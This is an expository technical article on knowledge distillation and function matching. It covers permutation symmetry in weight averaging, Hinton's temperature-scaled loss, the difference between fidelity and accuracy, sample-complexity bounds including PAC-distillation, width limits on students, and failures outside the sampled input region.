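# Transferring behaviour between neural networks by matching their outputs: knowledge distillation and its limits

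## The objective: training one network to reproduce another's outputs

Knowledge distillation is a method for training one neural network to imitate another. A trained network, the teacher, computes its outputs on a set of inputs. A training algorithm then adjusts a second network, the student, until its outputs on the same inputs come close to the teacher's. Engineers mostly use the method to replace a large, slow model with a small, fast one that gives nearly the same answers.

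Distillation is the best-known form of function matching, a more general procedure in which a student network minimises its disagreement with a target function, such as a teacher network, on a chosen set of inputs called the transfer set. The student and teacher need not share a size, design or history. This generality is most of the method's appeal and also the source of its difficulty. Training compares the two networks only at their outputs and on finitely many inputs, but users care about the student's answers to untested inputs, and sometimes about what it could do after a little more training.

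### Networks, weights and outputs

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. The plainest design, the multilayer perceptron, works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, and passes every entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function σ. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With a single layer between input and output, the whole network is

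f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

where x might hold the brightness of each pixel in an image. (Real networks also add a constant, the bias, to each entry, which makes no difference to the argument below.) Each entry of σ(W₁ x) is the activity of one hidden unit. Row 5 of W₁ fixes which input patterns activate unit 5, and column 5 of W₂ fixes what unit 5 contributes to each output.

A network's weights start at values called the initialisation, which are usually small random numbers. The training algorithm takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a measure of error, called the loss, would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Two networks trained from different random values are called independently trained, and they end with quite different weights but often nearly the same performance. The initialisation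 can also be the weights of an already trained network, and training from there is called fine-tuning.

A network that sorts its inputs into c classes ends in c raw scores, the logits, one per class. The softmax function turns logits z₁, …, z_c into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 20 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A language model has the same kind of output, with the tokens of its vocabulary (words and fragments of words) in place of classes. At every position in a text, it assigns each token a probability of coming next.

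### Why copying or averaging weights fails

Copying all of a teacher network's weights into a student with the same architecture duplicates the teacher. This doesn't help when the student is smaller, or when the goal is to transfer only part of the teacher's behaviour to a network that already has abilities of its own. Partial transfer would require copying some of the weights or averaging the two sets. Both operations assume that the weight in a given position does the same job in both networks, which is generally not true of independently trained networks.

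Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Unit 1 passes on the first input, unit 2 passes on the second, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2, so for positive inputs the network computes x₁ − x₂. Swapping the hidden units, together with the weights leading into and out of them, gives a second network that computes the same function on every input. Its unit 1 passes on the second input, its unit 2 passes on the first, and its output is unit 2 minus unit 1. If the two networks' weights are averaged, each hidden unit receives half the sum of the inputs, but the output weights (1 and −1 in one network, −1 and 1 in the other) cancel to zero, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

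The same thing holds at any size. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a list. Replace W₁ by P W₁ and W₂ by W₂ Pᵀ. Because σ acts on each entry separately, reordering before σ is the same as reordering after it, and PᵀP does nothing, so

W₂ Pᵀ σ(P W₁ x) = W₂ PᵀP σ(W₁ x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

for every x. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, trace the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and count the orderings. A perceptron with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ of them, all computing the same function. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. Which ordering a training run ends up with depends only on its random seed, so unit 5 in one network has no counterpart at position 5 in the other.

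Ainsworth and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different initialisations on three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) and computed the loss at points along the straight line between each pair's weights. Plain averaging made performance substantially worse. When they first reordered the hidden units of one network to resemble those of the other, the rise in loss disappeared on MNIST and, for sufficiently wide networks, on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it only shrank by 67%. Some rise also remained for networks of ordinary width on CIFAR-10, which suggested to them that reordering is only part of the explanation. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) later showed a much larger loss of performance after matching and merging than Ainsworth and colleagues had reported.

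Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a further ambiguity. An attention head, the component that determines how much each token draws on every other, computes its scores from two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, but only through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying one matrix by a number c and dividing the other by c therefore leaves the head's behaviour unchanged. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* that averaging two such equivalent heads, matrix by matrix, multiplies the original scores by (1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4. This factor is about 2.8 for c = 9 and grows without limit as c does. Averaging two heads that behave identically can therefore produce one that behaves differently, even when every unit is in the right order.

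Networks that share an initialisation are one exception, and can often be averaged. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (Chijiwa, 2023) summarises earlier results in which such networks, if they also saw the data in the same order early in training, tended to have a low-loss straight line between them, while other pairs generally did not. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a shared initialisation fixes the order of the units in both networks before they begin to diverge. Very wide networks are the other exception. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which independently trained networks still worked after averaging, with no reordering, when each hidden layer had about 8,192 units and the logits were rescaled at the end.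 Each model's weights almost cancel the other's internal activity, so the merged network runs both computations side by side and adds their logits, without matching the units of one model to those of the other.

Reordering a network's hidden units does not change the order of its outputs. Output 3 of a digit classifier stands for the digit 3 in every network trained on the task, whatever its size or random seed, and the same is true of each token in a vocabulary that two language models share. Outputs can therefore be compared between networks whose hidden units do not correspond. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, thought research had been held back because people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its particular weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could survive a change of architecture. They proposed treating that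 knowledge as a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors.

### The objective and its four choices

Write f for the target function, s(x; θ) for the output of a student with weights θ, x₁, …, xₙ for the inputs in the transfer set, and D for some measure of distance between two outputs. Function matching chooses θ to minimise

(1/n) Σₖ D( f(xₖ), s(xₖ; θ) )

The training algorithm is the ordinary one described above, with D in place of the usual error against true labels. Methods differ only in the target function, the transfer set, the part of the output used, and the choice of D.

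The target function is usually the mapping that a single trained teacher computes, but it can also be the averaged output of several networks, called an ensemble. There is more than one way to average. *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean on the same work, gives the example of two models that assign three classes the probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, 0.8, 0.1. The arithmetic mean is 0.2, 0.5, 0.3. The geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging the logits, is about 0.22, 0.50, 0.28 after rescaling to sum to one. The two targets are close here, but they are different functions, so a student trained on one does not learn the other.

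The transfer set can consist of any inputs that the teacher can process. They need no true labels, since the teacher supplies the targets. Common sources are the teacher's own training data, fresh unlabelled data of the same kind, and synthetic inputs. Ba and Caruana found in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014) that the procedure works best with a very large unlabelled set that excludes the teacher's training points, because the teacher has probably overfitted those points by fitting accidents of the data. Hinton and colleagues reused the original training set and were satisfied with the result.

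The student can be trained to match all or part of the teacher's output. The designers may read every logit, every probability, or only the class with the highest score. An outsider who queries a commercial language model often gets only the generated text, which amounts to one sampled token at each position. A single class or token is a hard label, and the full list of probabilities is a soft label. Hinton and colleagues point out in the slides that a hard label drawn from N classes carries at most log N bits of information about the target function. Soft labels generally constrain the student much more. Converting logits to probabilities also loses information. Ba and Caruana give the example of logits 10, 20, 30 for one input and −10, 0, 10 for another. The probabilities are identical, so a student trained on them cannot tell the two cases apart.

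That leaves the distance D, for which three candidates account for most of the literature:

- Squared error on logits, ½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − vᵢ)², where v holds the teacher's logits and z the student's.
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's q: KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero only when the two distributions are equal.
- Top-answer disagreement, which is 1 if the two networks rank different classes highest and 0 if they rank the same one highest.

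KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If the teacher's distribution p gives two classes 0.5 each and the student's distribution q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(p‖q) is 0.51 and KL(q‖p) is 0.37. Distillation conventionally puts the teacher first, though some work on language models uses the reverse order. For a fixed teacher, KL(p‖q) differs from the cross-entropy −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ only by a constant, so minimising either trains the same student, and papers use the two almost interchangeably.

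Disagreement is the easiest distance to interpret, but it can't be used directly as a training objective. A small change in the weights almost never changes which class ranks first, so the slope of this measure is zero nearly everywhere and gives the training algorithm no direction to move in. Practitioners therefore train on KL divergence or squared error and report disagreement afterwards. Disagreement and KL divergence can rank students differently. If a teacher assigns two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a student that assigns them 0.49 and 0.51 picks a different class, yet the KL divergence is only 0.0008. A student that assigns them 0.99 and 0.01 picks the same class as the teacher, but the divergence is about 1.57.

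### An average over a sample, an average over a distribution

The objective above averages over n particular inputs. What its users want to be small is usually another quantity, the expected distance over the whole distribution 𝒟 from which inputs come:

E over x drawn from 𝒟 of D( f(x), s(x; θ) )

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) bases a formal definition of distillation on this difference. The error of a student g is the probability that g(x) differs from f(x) for an input x drawn from 𝒟. The distillation algorithm does not know 𝒟 and receives only independent samples from it. It also receives the full teacher, including its weights, which function matching does not use. The algorithm succeeds if, with high probability over the samples, the student's error over all of 𝒟 is small.

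Training makes the sample average an unfair estimate of the average over 𝒟, because the algorithm selects the student, from an enormous number of possible ones, for its low average on the sample. The estimate would be fair for a student fixed in advance. Mathematical bounds on the gap between the two averages exist under specific assumptions. However large n is, a student can come very close to the teacher on average over 𝒟 and still differ completely on a kind of input that 𝒟 almost never produces, because the average weights each input by its frequency. If the student's eventual users supply inputs from another distribution, neither average describes how closely the student will match the teacher on them.

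### From model compression to distillation, 2006 to 2015

Researchers have tried to turn trained networks into simpler models since at least the 1990s, when they extracted logical rules and decision trees from them; Boix-Adserà lists many of these attempts. Present practice grew out of a method called model compression, which Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published in 2006. Ensembles were then the most accurate predictors available, but they were far too large to deploy. According to Ba and Caruana, the 2006 team passed unlabelled data through a large ensemble, collected its scores, and trained one small neural network on those scores without using the original labels. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

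Here the target function was an ensemble, the transfer set was unlabelled data, and the outputs were the ensemble's scores. Ba and Caruana used the same method to test whether deep networks compute functions that shallow ones cannot represent. They trained students with a single large hidden layer to reproduce the logits of deep teachers, with squared error as D. This worked better than using KL divergence or squared error on probabilities.

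*Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* compares shallow networks trained on true labels with shallow networks trained to match an ensemble's logits. On TIMIT, a speech dataset used for identifying sounds, a shallow network with 8,000 hidden units had a 23.1% error rate when trained on the labels. An ensemble of nine convolutional networks (which slide small filters along the input) had an error rate of 18.5%. A shallow network of the same size as the first, trained to match the ensemble's logits, reached 21.6%, slightly better than a three-layer network of similar size trained on labels. The effect was larger on CIFAR-10. There, a shallow network with one convolutional layer in front had an error rate of 21.8% when trained on labels and 14.2% when trained on the logits of a four-network ensemble, which itself reached 11.0%. The CIFAR-10 experiment added a million unlabelled photographs to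 the 50,000 training images. No such extra data existed for TIMIT, and the paper attributes the remaining gap between student and ensemble on TIMIT to that lack. It concludes that a shallow network could represent a function that the training algorithm was unable to find from the labels alone.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method distillation a year later. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from the same year, describes their procedure as similar in principle to the 2006 one and uses the word more broadly, for any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. Hinton and colleagues interpreted the outputs differently from the earlier work. A good classifier is nearly certain of its answer on most inputs, and it differs from other good classifiers in the tiny probabilities it gives the wrong answers. It may give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and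 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse. These differences show which 2s look like 3s. Training on ordinary probabilities hardly uses this information, because numbers so close to zero add almost nothing to the loss. Working with logits is one remedy, but Hinton and colleagues preferred to soften the probabilities.

Their best-known test used MNIST. A large network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. It was trained with heavy regularisation (constraints that discourage overfitting) and on images shifted by up to two pixels. A smaller network with two hidden layers of 800 units, trained without regularisation or shifted images, made 146 errors. When the same small network was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74. None of its own training images were shifted, so any tolerance of shifts it learned must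 have come through the large network's outputs.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised most examples of a digit it had never seen in training. Most of the errors arose because its bias for class 3 was much too low. Raising that bias by 3.5 cut the total to 109, with 14 errors on threes. A transfer set of only 7s and 8s gave 47.3% errors, or 13.2% after a similar correction. These results show that the teacher's small probabilities for "3" on images of other digits hold a good deal of information about threes, and they are often cited as proof that a student can learn about things absent from its transfer set. However, the corrections were chosen to give the best performance on the test set, so the corrected figures are somewhat optimistic. The digits are also made of the same strokes,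 so the result may not extend to classes that have less in common.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" also reports a test closer to commercial use, on a speech-recognition model with about 85 million parameters, a slightly outdated version of the one in Android's voice search. A single model classified 58.9% of short stretches of audio correctly, an ensemble of ten reached 61.1%, and one student distilled from the ensemble reached 60.8%. The complete system got 10.9% of words wrong with the single model and 10.7% with either the ensemble or the student.

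### Hinton's loss and the effect of temperature

Softening works by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

qᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A teacher with logits 5, 2 and 0 for three classes gives probabilities of about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006 at temperature 1. At temperature 4 the logits become 1.25, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16. The order of the classes is the same, but the wrong answers now make up 43% of the total, so a student that gets their relative sizes wrong has a higher loss. As T grows further, all three probabilities approach one third.

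Write p(T) for the teacher's probabilities at temperature T, q(T) for the student's, y for the true label as a distribution (1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere), and H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ for the cross-entropy. Hinton's loss on one input is then

L = α H(y, q(1)) + (1 − α) T² H(p(T), q(T))

The left term is the ordinary training loss on the true label. The right term trains the student to match the teacher's softened outputs, with the same temperature applied to both networks. After training, the student runs at temperature 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the true labels count, and with α = 0 the loss is pure function matching. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the labels than on the teacher. They found that the labels still helped, because a student usually cannot match the soft targets exactly and erring toward the correct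 answer does less harm. The recipe has barely changed in ten years, and *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mixture of a softened KL term and a label term.

The factor T² keeps the two terms of the loss in proportion. Without it, the gradient from the soft targets would shrink roughly as 1/T², so raising the temperature would unintentionally reduce the teacher's influence on the student. This scaling follows from a short calculation, which also links Hinton's loss to the logit matching of Ba and Caruana.

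Let C = H(p(T), q(T)), with student logits z, teacher logits v and c classes. The logarithm of a softened probability is log qⱼ = zⱼ/T − log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T). Its derivative with respect to zᵢ is (1 − qᵢ)/T when j = i and −qᵢ/T otherwise. Weighting these by −pⱼ and summing over j, with the pⱼ adding up to 1, gives

∂C/∂zᵢ = (1/T) (qᵢ − pᵢ)

Now suppose that T is large compared with all the logits. Then exp(zᵢ/T) is close to 1 + zᵢ/T. Suppose also that the logits have mean zero on this input, for student and teacher alike, so that Σⱼ zⱼ = Σⱼ vⱼ = 0. The denominator of the softmax is then close to c, and

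qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T)/c  and  pᵢ ≈ (1 + vᵢ/T)/c

so that ∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(cT²). This is the shrinkage that the factor T² has to undo. Multiplying by it leaves

T² ∂C/∂zᵢ → (zᵢ − vᵢ)/c

which is exactly the gradient of the squared error (1/2c) Σᵢ (zᵢ − vᵢ)². At high temperature, then, distillation becomes logit matching.

The zero-mean condition matters because softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits. Matching softmax outputs therefore cannot make the student reproduce the teacher's average logit at any temperature, whereas squared error on the raw logits penalises a mismatch in that average. The logits for Ba and Caruana's two inputs, 10, 20, 30 and −10, 0, 10, become identical once their means are subtracted, so the high-temperature limit of Hinton's loss does not distinguish them.

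A numerical example helps show how the emphasis shifts with T. The teacher again has logits 5, 2 and 0, and the student has logits 1, 0 and −1. After centring, the teacher's logits are 2.67, −0.33 and −2.33, so the student's first logit is too low by 1.67, its second too high by 0.33 and its third too high by 1.33.

| Temperature | Teacher's probabilities | Gradient on the student's three logits, factor T² included |
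|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.946, 0.047, 0.006 | −0.28, 0.20, 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.57, 0.27, 0.16 | −0.60, 0.23, 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.38, 0.33, 0.30 | −0.57, 0.14, 0.44 |
| limit | one third each | −0.56, 0.11, 0.44 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient. At temperature 1 it pushes the second logit down more than twice as hard as the third, although the third is four times as far from its target, because both networks give class 3 very little probability. At temperature 20 the third logit gets about three times the push of the second, and as the temperature rises further the ratio approaches four, the same as the ratio of their distances. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) describes this limit as giving every class logit equal significance, whatever it contributes to the prediction.

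Giving all logits equal weight can help or hurt the student. The teacher's training barely constrains its very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise, but they may also carry useful information about how the teacher generalises. Hinton and colleagues treated this as an empirical question, and on MNIST the answer depended on the size of the student. With 300 or more units in each layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked clearly better than higher or lower ones. They took this as a sign that a student too small to absorb everything benefits from ignoring the large negative logits.

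### Training loss, fidelity and accuracy

A distillation run can succeed by one measure and fail by another, but papers have often reported a single number as if it were conclusive. The training loss is the objective, the average of D over the transfer set, measured at the end of training. If it stays high, the student has failed to match the teacher even on the training inputs, either because the student is too small or because the training algorithm did not find the right weights.

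Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on inputs that played no part in training. Stanton and colleagues measure it in two ways. Agreement, or top-1 agreement, is the share of m test inputs on which both networks give the same top answer:

(1/m) Σₖ 1[ teacher's top class on xₖ = student's top class on xₖ ]

where 1[·] counts 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The average predictive KL is the mean of KL(p‖q) over the same inputs, and it is sensitive to every probability, not only the largest. A low training loss together with low fidelity points to a problem of identifiability: the transfer set did not contain enough to single out the teacher's function among all those that fit.

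Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the student gives the true answer, whatever the teacher answers. A perfectly faithful student would make the same mistakes as its teacher and have the same accuracy, so a student with better accuracy must differ from its teacher on some inputs. Most early successes of distillation were in accuracy. Hinton's student made 74 errors and its teacher 67, but we can't tell from these counts whether the two networks got the same images wrong.

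Agreement is hard to interpret for a related reason. The teacher and the distilled student misclassify 67 and 74 of the 10,000 test images, so they must agree on at least 9,859. But the small network trained on labels alone, which makes 146 errors, must also agree with the teacher on at least 9,787. Two accurate classifiers agree mostly because both are right. To separate copying from shared accuracy, Stanton and colleagues train a second student in the same way from a different, independently trained teacher, and compare how often each student agrees with the original teacher. If the second student agrees as often as the first, the agreement comes from student and teacher both being good at the task, and distillation has passed on nothing specific to that teacher.

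## Theory: what agreement on a finite sample guarantees

An agreement rate measured on test inputs is an estimate of the rate on other inputs. Its accuracy depends on whether the test inputs were used to choose the student and whether the other inputs come from the same distribution.

### One fixed student and fresh inputs

If a student disagrees with its teacher on a fraction ε of the inputs that 𝒟 produces, and its training ended before the test inputs were drawn, then the probability that n independent inputs from 𝒟 include no disagreement is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01 and n = 299 this is 0.0495, so a student with a disagreement rate of 1% or more would pass a test of 299 random inputs less than 5% of the time. A tester who finds no disagreement in 299 such inputs can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. More generally, n inputs without a disagreement rule out rates above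 about 3/n with the same confidence. This result does not depend on the size of the networks or the number of possible inputs.

Such a check easily misses rare behaviour. If the student differs from the teacher on one input in 10,000, then 299 random inputs miss the difference about 97% of the time, and catching it with 95% probability takes about 30,000 inputs. A service that answers a million queries a day would encounter the same difference about a hundred times a day. The check doesn't cover inputs that 𝒟 never produces, however many samples the tester draws. Differences between the models can also be deliberate. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that two models can be indistinguishable to any efficient tester and still differ on some inputs.

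A student retrained after a failed check also has to be tested on new inputs. If the developer reuses the same 299 inputs, they influence which student the developer keeps, and the calculation no longer applies.

### Students chosen by their fit to the sample

Training selects the student for its agreement on the transfer set, so a bound for this case has to allow for every student that training could have returned. Let G be a finite class of possible students, |G| its size, and call a student bad if its disagreement rate over 𝒟 exceeds ε. One particular bad student agrees with the teacher on all n inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). The chance that at least one bad student does so is therefore at most |G| exp(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

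n ≥ ( ln|G| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

With that many inputs, every student that matches the teacher on the whole transfer set has a disagreement rate of at most ε, except with probability δ. It doesn't matter how the training algorithm found the student.

With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 69,600 inputs. Nearly all of that comes from ln|G|, which is 693, while ln(1/δ) is 3. A class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ students is tiny for neural networks, since 1,000 bits can store only 31 weights at the usual 32-bit precision. Hinton's MNIST student has about 1.28 million weights and biases, for which the formula gives 2.8 billion inputs, far more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST. Yet that student and its teacher disagreed on at most 141 of the 10,000 test images.

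The formula is so far off because it covers the worst student that fits the sample, and gradient descent does not search for that student. The number of inputs it gives is sufficient but not necessary. Measuring how far real students disagree with their teachers takes experiments, which the section on image classifiers covers.

Real students rarely match the teacher on every training input. When they don't, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average can be from the true average) replaces the simple product above. The number of inputs needed to keep the true disagreement rate within ε of the sample rate becomes (ln|G| + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²). For the same 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, this is about 3.5 million inputs, fifty times as many as before.

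For infinite classes, the VC dimension usually takes the place of ln|G|, up to constants and sometimes a logarithmic factor. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.

A language model that writes one token at a time can go wrong at any step, and one wrong token spoils the rest of the text. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) studies an algorithm that nevertheless needs no more examples to copy a teacher that writes long texts than one that writes short texts. With a two-token vocabulary and a class of VC dimension d, a number of example texts of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε is enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, to reproduce the whole text correctly on all but a fraction ε of prompts.

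The algorithm trains several generators on random resamples of the examples and lets them vote on each token. For texts of 1,000 tokens and δ = 0.05, it needs 16 generators. A single generator that fits every example can need more examples as the texts get longer, because it has to be right at every step, while generators that vote may make their errors at different steps. Altabaa and colleagues then distil the 16 generators into one, using extra unlabelled prompts. These results assume that the teacher is deterministic and belongs to the student's class, and that the training algorithm can find a generator that fits its examples exactly.

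### PAC-distillation: what knowing the teacher saves

The bounds so far use only the teacher's labels on n inputs. A developer who owns the teacher knows much more, and Boix-Adserà asks how much this extra knowledge helps. The definition of distillation in the previous section is called PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. For a class F of possible teachers and a class G of possible students, F is (ε, δ)-distillable into G with n samples if some algorithm, for every distribution 𝒟 and every teacher f in F, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a student from G whose disagreement rate with f is at most ε.

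Ordinary PAC-learning has the same definition, except that the algorithm receives the labels f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) instead of f itself, so both f and 𝒟 are unknown. Distillation, where only 𝒟 is unknown, is never harder than PAC-learning, because an algorithm that has f can compute the labels and learn from them. If the teacher and student classes are the same, distillation is trivial, since the algorithm can return the teacher.

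Boix-Adserà's main result on sample size concerns perfect distillation, in which F can be distilled into a fixed class G for every ε and δ above zero. If the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can, then ln(1/δ)/ε samples, rounded up, are enough. This number does not depend on the size of G. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 it is 300, almost the same as for a check on one fixed student.

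The reason is easiest to see when there are only N possible inputs, each with probability 1/N under 𝒟. Perfect distillation means that G contains a student that disagrees with the teacher at a rate below 1/(2N). A single disagreement would make the rate at least 1/N, so this student never disagrees. An algorithm with unlimited computing time can find it without any samples.

The argument needs one more step when texts can be any length. By the same reasoning, for each length m there is a student g_m that agrees with the teacher on every text of up to m tokens. The algorithm draws n texts from 𝒟 and returns g_m, where m is the length of the longest. This student can fail only on texts longer than any in the sample. Its disagreement rate exceeds ε only if more than a fraction ε of the texts from 𝒟 are longer than all n drawn, which happens with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most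 δ. The ln|G| term came from using the sample to eliminate bad students. Here the algorithm eliminates them using its knowledge of the teacher, and it uses the sample only to choose m.

This much sampling is sometimes unavoidable. In Boix-Adserà's example, the inputs are the positive whole numbers and the teacher always outputs 0. Student i outputs 0 on numbers up to i and 1 on all larger ones, so every student is wrong on some inputs, but a large enough i makes the error as small as one likes. If 𝒟 produces the number 1 with probability 99% and some unknown, enormous number otherwise, an algorithm can't know how large i must be until it draws the enormous number, which takes on the order of 1/ε samples.

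The theorem shows that g_m exists but gives no efficient way to find it. Finding it means searching for a student that agrees with the teacher on every text of up to m tokens, and the number of such texts grows exponentially with m. Function matching avoids that search by comparing the networks only on the transfer set, so the theorem's guarantee for 300 samples does not cover a student trained on a teacher's answers to 300 random prompts.

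Knowing the teacher can still save computation when the teacher's function has a simple structure. Suppose a function of d yes-or-no inputs depends on only k of them. Learning it from noisy examples is thought to take on the order of dᵏ steps, or 10³⁰ for d = 1,000 and k = 10. If a trained network already computes the function, an algorithm that chooses its own inputs can recover it with about 2ᵏ log(1/δ) + k log d evaluations of the network and no samples from 𝒟. In this example, that is roughly 3,000 evaluations, up to a constant factor.

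Evaluations alone are not enough for networks that compute decision trees, because the general problem remains NP-hard. Boix-Adserà gives a polynomial-time algorithm for trees of limited depth that also uses the network's internal activity. The algorithm requires each partial path through the tree to be a linear function of that activity.

*Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) studies parity functions, which output whether the number of active bits in a hidden subset of the input is even or odd. It gives a lower bound for one-stage distillation of these functions and a better result for a scheme that first uses the teacher's first layer to show the student which bits matter. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) looks for efficient ways to distil a large model into a small graph neural network, assuming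 that one linear layer on top of the large model's representation would solve the task.

### When no student can match the teacher exactly

A small student usually cannot reproduce a large teacher at any setting of its weights. The best available guarantee is then a weaker one, agnostic distillation, in which the student disagrees with the teacher at a rate within ε of the lowest rate any model in its class achieves. That lowest rate may be large. If the teacher always answers 0 and the student class contains only a model that always answers 1, that model meets the agnostic standard but disagrees with the teacher on every input.

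The number of samples needed can also grow without limit. In another of Boix-Adserà's constructions, the teacher outputs 0 on all of 2m inputs, which come in m pairs. Each student outputs 1 on exactly one member of every pair and 0 on the other. Every student therefore makes m mistakes, and the best one makes them on the member of each pair that 𝒟 produces less often. Knowing the teacher perfectly doesn't help, because only samples show which member that is. The algorithm needs at least m/(20,000ε²) samples, which is m/2 for ε = 0.01. For some classes, no finite number of samples is enough.

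These results do not say how large the lowest rate is for a real student. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, propose a formula based on the student's width, the number of units in its hidden layers. They think of a network's internal activity as a combination of features, directions that each stand for some property of the input. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. If each feature is inactive a fraction α of the time, they take the number of features per dimension to be

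g(α) = 1 / ( (1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α)) )

a result they draw from the theory of recovering sparse signals. A student of width d then has room for d·g(α) features. If it keeps the most important ones, and if the hidden layer is the main bottleneck, the features that don't fit set a floor under the distillation loss that no further training can remove. They sketch a proof for a single hidden layer and rely on experiments for deeper networks.

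Their main experiment distilled Pythia-410M, a language model of width 1,024, into five students of the same depth. Using a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits internal activity into rarely active features), they estimated that the teacher's middle layer held about 28,665 features. Under the formula, a layer can hold about 27 features per dimension, so a student would need a width of about 1,065 to hold them all.

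| Student width | Parameters | Features the formula allows | Final KL divergence per token, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.586 |

The losses are in the predicted order and are close to a linear function of the formula's floors, with two fitted constants (R² = 0.993). But width cannot explain the loss of 0.586 in the last row, because a student as wide as the teacher could match it exactly by having the same weights. That loss must come from training that fell short. Sarkar and Deka treat it as a baseline common to all widths, but some of the narrower students' loss above that baseline may have the same cause. The critical width cannot be an exact threshold, because the teacher held 28,665 features in a layer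 whose capacity under the formula is only 27,568. Width and parameter count also changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It is good evidence that narrower students end further from the teacher under the same training, but weaker evidence for the formula's explanation.

Simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of the 128-wide student could still recognise French, computer code and legal text about as well as classifiers trained on the teacher's. Sarkar and Deka conclude that a narrow student loses thousands of fine distinctions but no single recognisable ability.

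### Agreement inside the sampled region, disagreement outside it

Two networks can match almost perfectly wherever they are compared and still differ elsewhere. In *Transformations between deep neural networks*, Bertalan, Dietrich and Kevrekidis (2020) trained two networks on the function f(x) = −x², using 10,240 points between −1 and 0. The first had a single hidden unit, and the second had 24 units in three hidden layers. Both used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. Their training errors were about 0.000006 and 0.00002, respectively.

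The training data left out the interval between 0 and 1, where the true function turns and goes back down to −1. The output of a network with one tanh unit can only rise everywhere or fall everywhere. The smaller network learned to rise from −1 to 0 on the left half, so it has to keep rising on the right, and at x = 1 it is off by about 1 or more. The larger network can both rise and fall. It learned a different function, and its outputs could not be matched one to one with the smaller network's over the full range.

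Neither network was the other's teacher, but the same thing would happen if the larger network had supplied the targets between −1 and 0. A million more points on the left half would not prevent the failure, because they would give no information about the right half. The sample-size bounds remain correct because they apply only to inputs from the sampled distribution.

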